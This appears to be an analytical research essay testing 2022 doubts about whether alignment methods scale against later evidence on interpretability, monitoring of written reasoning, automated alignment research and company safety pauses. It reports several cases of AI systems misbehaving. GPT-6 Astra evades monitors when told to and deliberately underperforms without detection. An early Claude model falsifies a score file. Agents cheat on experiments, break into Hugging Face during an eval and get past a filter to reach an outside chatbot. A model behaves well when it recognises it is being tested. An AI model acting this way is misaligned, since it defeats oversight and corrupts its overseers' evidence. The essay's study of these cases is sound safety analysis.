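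Neither of the survey's questions covers whether a method would work on systems more capable than people. The importance question is about what would follow if researchers solved the core challenges, so it assumes success. The harm it mentions could also come from quite ordinary systems. A monitor that stops careless AI agents from causing a $10 billion banking failure would deserve a 5 for importance, even if a more capable agent could easily evade it. The tractability question favours work that produces measurable results in two years, which counts against agendas aimed at much stronger systems.

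A promise score is therefore weak evidence of whether a method will scale. The shallow review's target case doesn't measure the chance of success either, but its theories of change include conditions a reader can check, such as whether a model's written reasoning stays readable. The survey's scores can show that specialists disagree, but not which condition they disagree about.

Some of the survey's best evidence on scalability is in the written answers. One respondent suggested that researchers may be able to detect hidden abilities they already suspect, but would find it much harder to detect ones nobody had thought of. More capable systems are likely to have more of these unsuspected abilities, which raises serious doubt about whether the method scales, yet the area still ranks sixth.

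O'Brien and colleagues suggest holding workshops to find out why experts rate areas as they do, and asking respondents to state their own field so that analysts can allow for bias. The workshops could bring out more doubts of this kind, especially if the organisers asked what would happen to each method once a system became more capable than the people using it.

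## How the scalability verdicts compare with later evidence

Some of the doubts Larsen and Lifland raised in 2022 are specific enough to compare with later experiments and events. The table lists five, with the kind of result that would count for or against each and how each doubt stood by autumn 2026.

| Verdict in 2022 | Would support it | Would count against it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks get harder to interpret as they grow | The same method explains less of a larger model | A measure of interpretability that rises with size | Weakened |
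| Written reasoning stays readable only if reinforcement learning doesn't push it elsewhere | Monitors catch less as developers use more reinforcement learning | Reasoning that stays readable after a lot of it | Supported, cause unclear |
| Automating alignment research depends on a slow takeoff | AI speeds up capability research much more than alignment research | Alignment research that keeps up with a sudden jump | Untested |
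| Evals help only if takeoff is slow and companies act on them | A dangerous ability that appears between two rounds of tests, or a warning that a company ignores | Tests that prevent harm even though abilities jump | One company has acted; takeoff untested |
| Theory won't connect with deep learning in time | AGI arrives first | A theoretical result that makes a large network safer | Untested |

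### Interpretability and size

Larsen had said that an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grew would change his mind. Others hoped to find one because larger networks might have concepts closer to human ones.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs report such an example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company trains models to be interpretable from the start instead of explaining them afterwards. Just before the layer that chooses the next word, the team adds a module that splits the model's internal state into labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts extracted from millions of documents. Since the prediction is a sum of these parts, anyone can calculate each concept's exact contribution.

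The team trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The larger models identified the concepts in a text more accurately, and more of each prediction went through labelled concepts. The module lowered performance slightly, and the drop did not grow with model size. The main model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

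This fits the wording of Larsen's request, but he was thinking of ordinary networks that researchers try to understand after training. The company also tested its own method on fairly small models, and it mostly measured the part of the model that it designed to be readable. The rest of the model could contain a plan that the library has no label for.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on ordinary large models. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its Claude models with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the network, they estimate how a small change in the internal state would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying this average to a particular state gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed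 to use, even if it never writes them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test that asks a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it is on the list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of the calculation. When they removed the most active of these patterns, the model remained fluent but could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

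The lens also produced findings relevant to safety. The word "manipulation" appeared on its list while an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file that it had been asked to improve honestly. The words "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even on ordinary requests in a model that other researchers had trained to write sabotaged code.

Neel Nanda reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he writes that he expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing technique reliably flags everything important.

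Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge limits. The lens can name only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and they can't make sense of some of its lists. They don't claim that monitoring these patterns is enough, because a bad habit that training has made automatic might bypass them. They don't know how the structure changes with a model's size, and Larsen's verdict depends on that.

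Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Nanda's team had already given up on complete reverse-engineering. Networks pack overlapping concepts into the same neurons, sometimes across several layers. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for separating these concepts, leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments on that part unreliable. Modern systems work over many steps and call outside tools, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

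The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It predicted that detectors built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team still calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and can't rule out that the approach would work with more time and investment.

Only some of these reasons concern size. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of research on one component of language models, comes closer to Larsen's argument. It argues that models with more than 70 billion parameters have too many combinations of components to analyse by hand, that concepts may overlap more in them, and that a single output may depend on more parts of the network. It presents the last two as possibilities rather than measured results.

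Larsen's doubt about complete reverse-engineering has therefore held up better than his reason for it. The researchers who gave up did not report a steady decline with size, and the one study that measured a trend found an improvement, although in models built to be interpretable. How much that study matters for the largest models depends on the cost of building them this way. In 2025 the DeepMind team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough. Madsen and colleagues have since estimated that their module, which takes up 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model, would take up less than 1% of a frontier model. Training one large model with the module would be a much better test than this projection.

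### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Gizmodo quotes the model's system card, a more detailed safety document from OpenAI, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

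Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9% on control over written reasoning, and describes the rise as an improvement. The rise is bad for oversight, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request can also leave things out of it.

These findings agree with Larsen's worry that the reasoning would become less useful to a reader, but they don't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times so the model can do more computation before it writes a word. OpenAI also changed its training data and the way it grades answers during reinforcement learning. Testing whether reinforcement learning was the cause would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with much more reinforcement learning than the other.

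The experts who spoke to Fortune worried mainly that other companies would take looping further until people couldn't follow the reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. Developers could follow the later advice never to train on the written reasoning and still lose it by changing the architecture, a route Larsen didn't discuss in 2022.

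OpenAI did not find evidence for Larsen's other fear, that models would hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The company takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model has to write out the steps of a hard task. That could change if a new design lets a model do more computation before writing each word, because tasks that now need written steps may stop needing them.

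The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning. The overview doesn't separate this effect from better alignment.

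Later evidence supports the verdict for anyone relying on the method in practice, because the readability of models' reasoning declined within a single generation. Monitoring still has some use, and OpenAI now applies misalignment monitoring to every outside use of Astra with tool access, but it concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. One candidate is the Jacobian lens, which looks for words that a model doesn't write.

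### Automated alignment researchers

Larsen thinks OpenAI's 2022 plan to have AI systems help align their successors would need a very slow takeoff. The best evidence on whether AI can do such research is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, done through an Anthropic fellowship. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including flattery, obeying disguised harmful requests, inventing facts and cheating on a goal. For each failure, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

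For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results but could not use data from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

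The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each test:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of three to five test scores, so a method that makes no progress on one test gets zero overall, however well it does on the others.

On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year of experience in technical safety also had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers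 closed 20%.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their second experiment is more informative about who supplies the useful ideas. Thirty new runs that started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. An earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that agents outperformed people, in that case at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

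The methods made all ten small models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted the methods because their check usually rejects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retrained the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

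The most relevant test of the plan that Larsen criticised is a smaller one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scored 72%.

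None of this evidence tests the claim about takeoff, but it weakens a different objection, that AI systems can't do useful alignment research until they are too dangerous to trust. The deception in the study is also much milder than the kind that concerned Larsen, in which a system behaves well to avoid being changed. The 85% figure is for a 2-billion-parameter model that, when pressured, makes statements it has the knowledge to reject.

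Chen and colleagues explain why takeoff speed could still be decisive. Harder failures may appear only when an agent works on something for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. As a rough illustration, 150 training runs of 30 minutes each take 75 hours, or 15 hours for five agents in parallel. At five days each, they would take 750 days, or 150 days for the five agents. Researchers might have that long in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one. Meanwhile, capability research could keep using quicker feedback.

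### What followed tests and what followed incidents

Larsen wasn't sure whether companies would slow down because of a test result. OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence on this.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which it hadn't yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. It paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a second Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

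Two other decisions followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The announcement came eleven days after the warning about Astra, so the warning may have contributed too.

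The second pause came in September and covered most training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces it to an agent that got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI acted after the kind of failure that tests are supposed to prevent.

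The Hugging Face attack happened during an eval, which is awkward for both categories because it means an eval can cause the kind of harm it is meant to warn about. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A company can also act on a result without stopping. According to its safety overview, after reaching the Critical level OpenAI added protections, including stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use, and then released Astra. Larsen had asked whether companies would "actually slow down". The GPT-6.1 decision is a clearer example of slowing down than the Astra one, although it concerned a public release, not the development of more capable systems.

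Larsen's two conditions also leave out a third, that the test measures what it is supposed to. Google DeepMind reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. A company that trusted the first result would have had no reason to slow down, even if it was willing to.

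The doubt about companies is weaker now that one has stopped a release because of a result. But that company's decisions in one summer are little evidence of what it would do with more to lose. The doubt about takeoff is untested, because Larsen was worried about a jump that leaves no time to run tests and respond between models, and OpenAI had that time.

### Theory with a deadline

Larsen's estimate of a less than 10% chance for infra-Bayesianism assumed that AGI was about ten years away, so his prediction runs to about 2032, and only the arrival of AGI could confirm it sooner. Even four years without any connection would be weak evidence for his prediction. If the 10% chance were spread evenly over ten years, it would fall only to about 6% after four years without a connection.

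A connection, on the other hand, could refute the prediction at any time. Part of the theory is meant to provide a way to determine whether a program is an agent and, if so, what goal it has. A useful first result would be to do this for a small trained network whose goal the researchers had chosen, so they could check the answer. Applying the method to larger networks would then show whether the calculation stayed practical.

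In Vanessa Kosoy's alignment proposal, as Larsen and Lifland describe it, the AI would identify the agents that existed before it, discard those that are too powerful or not humanlike, infer the goals of the rest and pursue a combination of them. Every step needs a definition of agency that works in the real world. Larsen also noted that, oddly, the theory requires the AI's goal to favour having more computations running, even ones that involve suffering. Someone may have to fix that before anybody would want to apply the theory to a powerful system.

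The case for starting with theory rests partly on chess. Researchers understood in principle how a machine could play perfectly, by searching every possible line of play, long before they could build a strong program. Claude Shannon described how to turn the idea into a practical program in 1950, and a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. The example supports the claim that theory can usefully come first, but it also supports Larsen's doubt about timing, since 47 years is far longer than he thought alignment researchers had.

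The number of papers in the 2025 shallow review measures activity and can't show a connection. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center is working closer to trained networks. If it certified its predictions of a large network's behaviour, that would count against a general verdict on theory, but not against Larsen's verdict on infra-Bayesianism, because infra-Bayesianism relies on different mathematics.

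### Systems that people can still check

In all these experiments, people could check whether the method had worked. Gurnee and colleagues knew that the animal in their question was a spider and which models their colleagues had trained to misbehave. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked on failures with established tests. OpenAI's testers knew when Astra was evading their monitors because they had told it to. Scalability matters most in cases such as a security audit that no person can assess, where there is no known answer to compare the result with.

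A success today is therefore weak evidence that a method will scale, because many methods that eventually break would also succeed today. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives a method a 30% chance of scaling, and a present-day test passes 95% of methods that scale and 80% of those that don't. A pass should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 34%, while a failure should lower it to about 10%. The same asymmetry holds whenever most methods are likely to pass, so the decline in Astra's monitorability should probably change readers' views more than the agents' success on ten measured failures.

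Larsen could accept all the encouraging results and keep his verdicts, because the verdicts are about systems that nobody has built. This keeps them from being refuted too early but also makes them hard to correct. His doubt about interpretability is more useful than his doubt about deception because he said what would change his mind about interpretability.

Researchers can get somewhat closer to the real problem by making the supervisor weaker than the model it supervises, while keeping a better judge in reserve to check the outcome. Work on supervising a strong model with a weaker one does this, as does, roughly, the experiment in which Sonnet 5 trained Opus 4.8. The gap in that experiment was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. Repeating it with much weaker supervisors would show whether the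 result gets worse gradually or collapses at some point. Extrapolating to systems more capable than any available judge would still be a guess, though a better-informed one than Larsen and Lifland could make in 2022.
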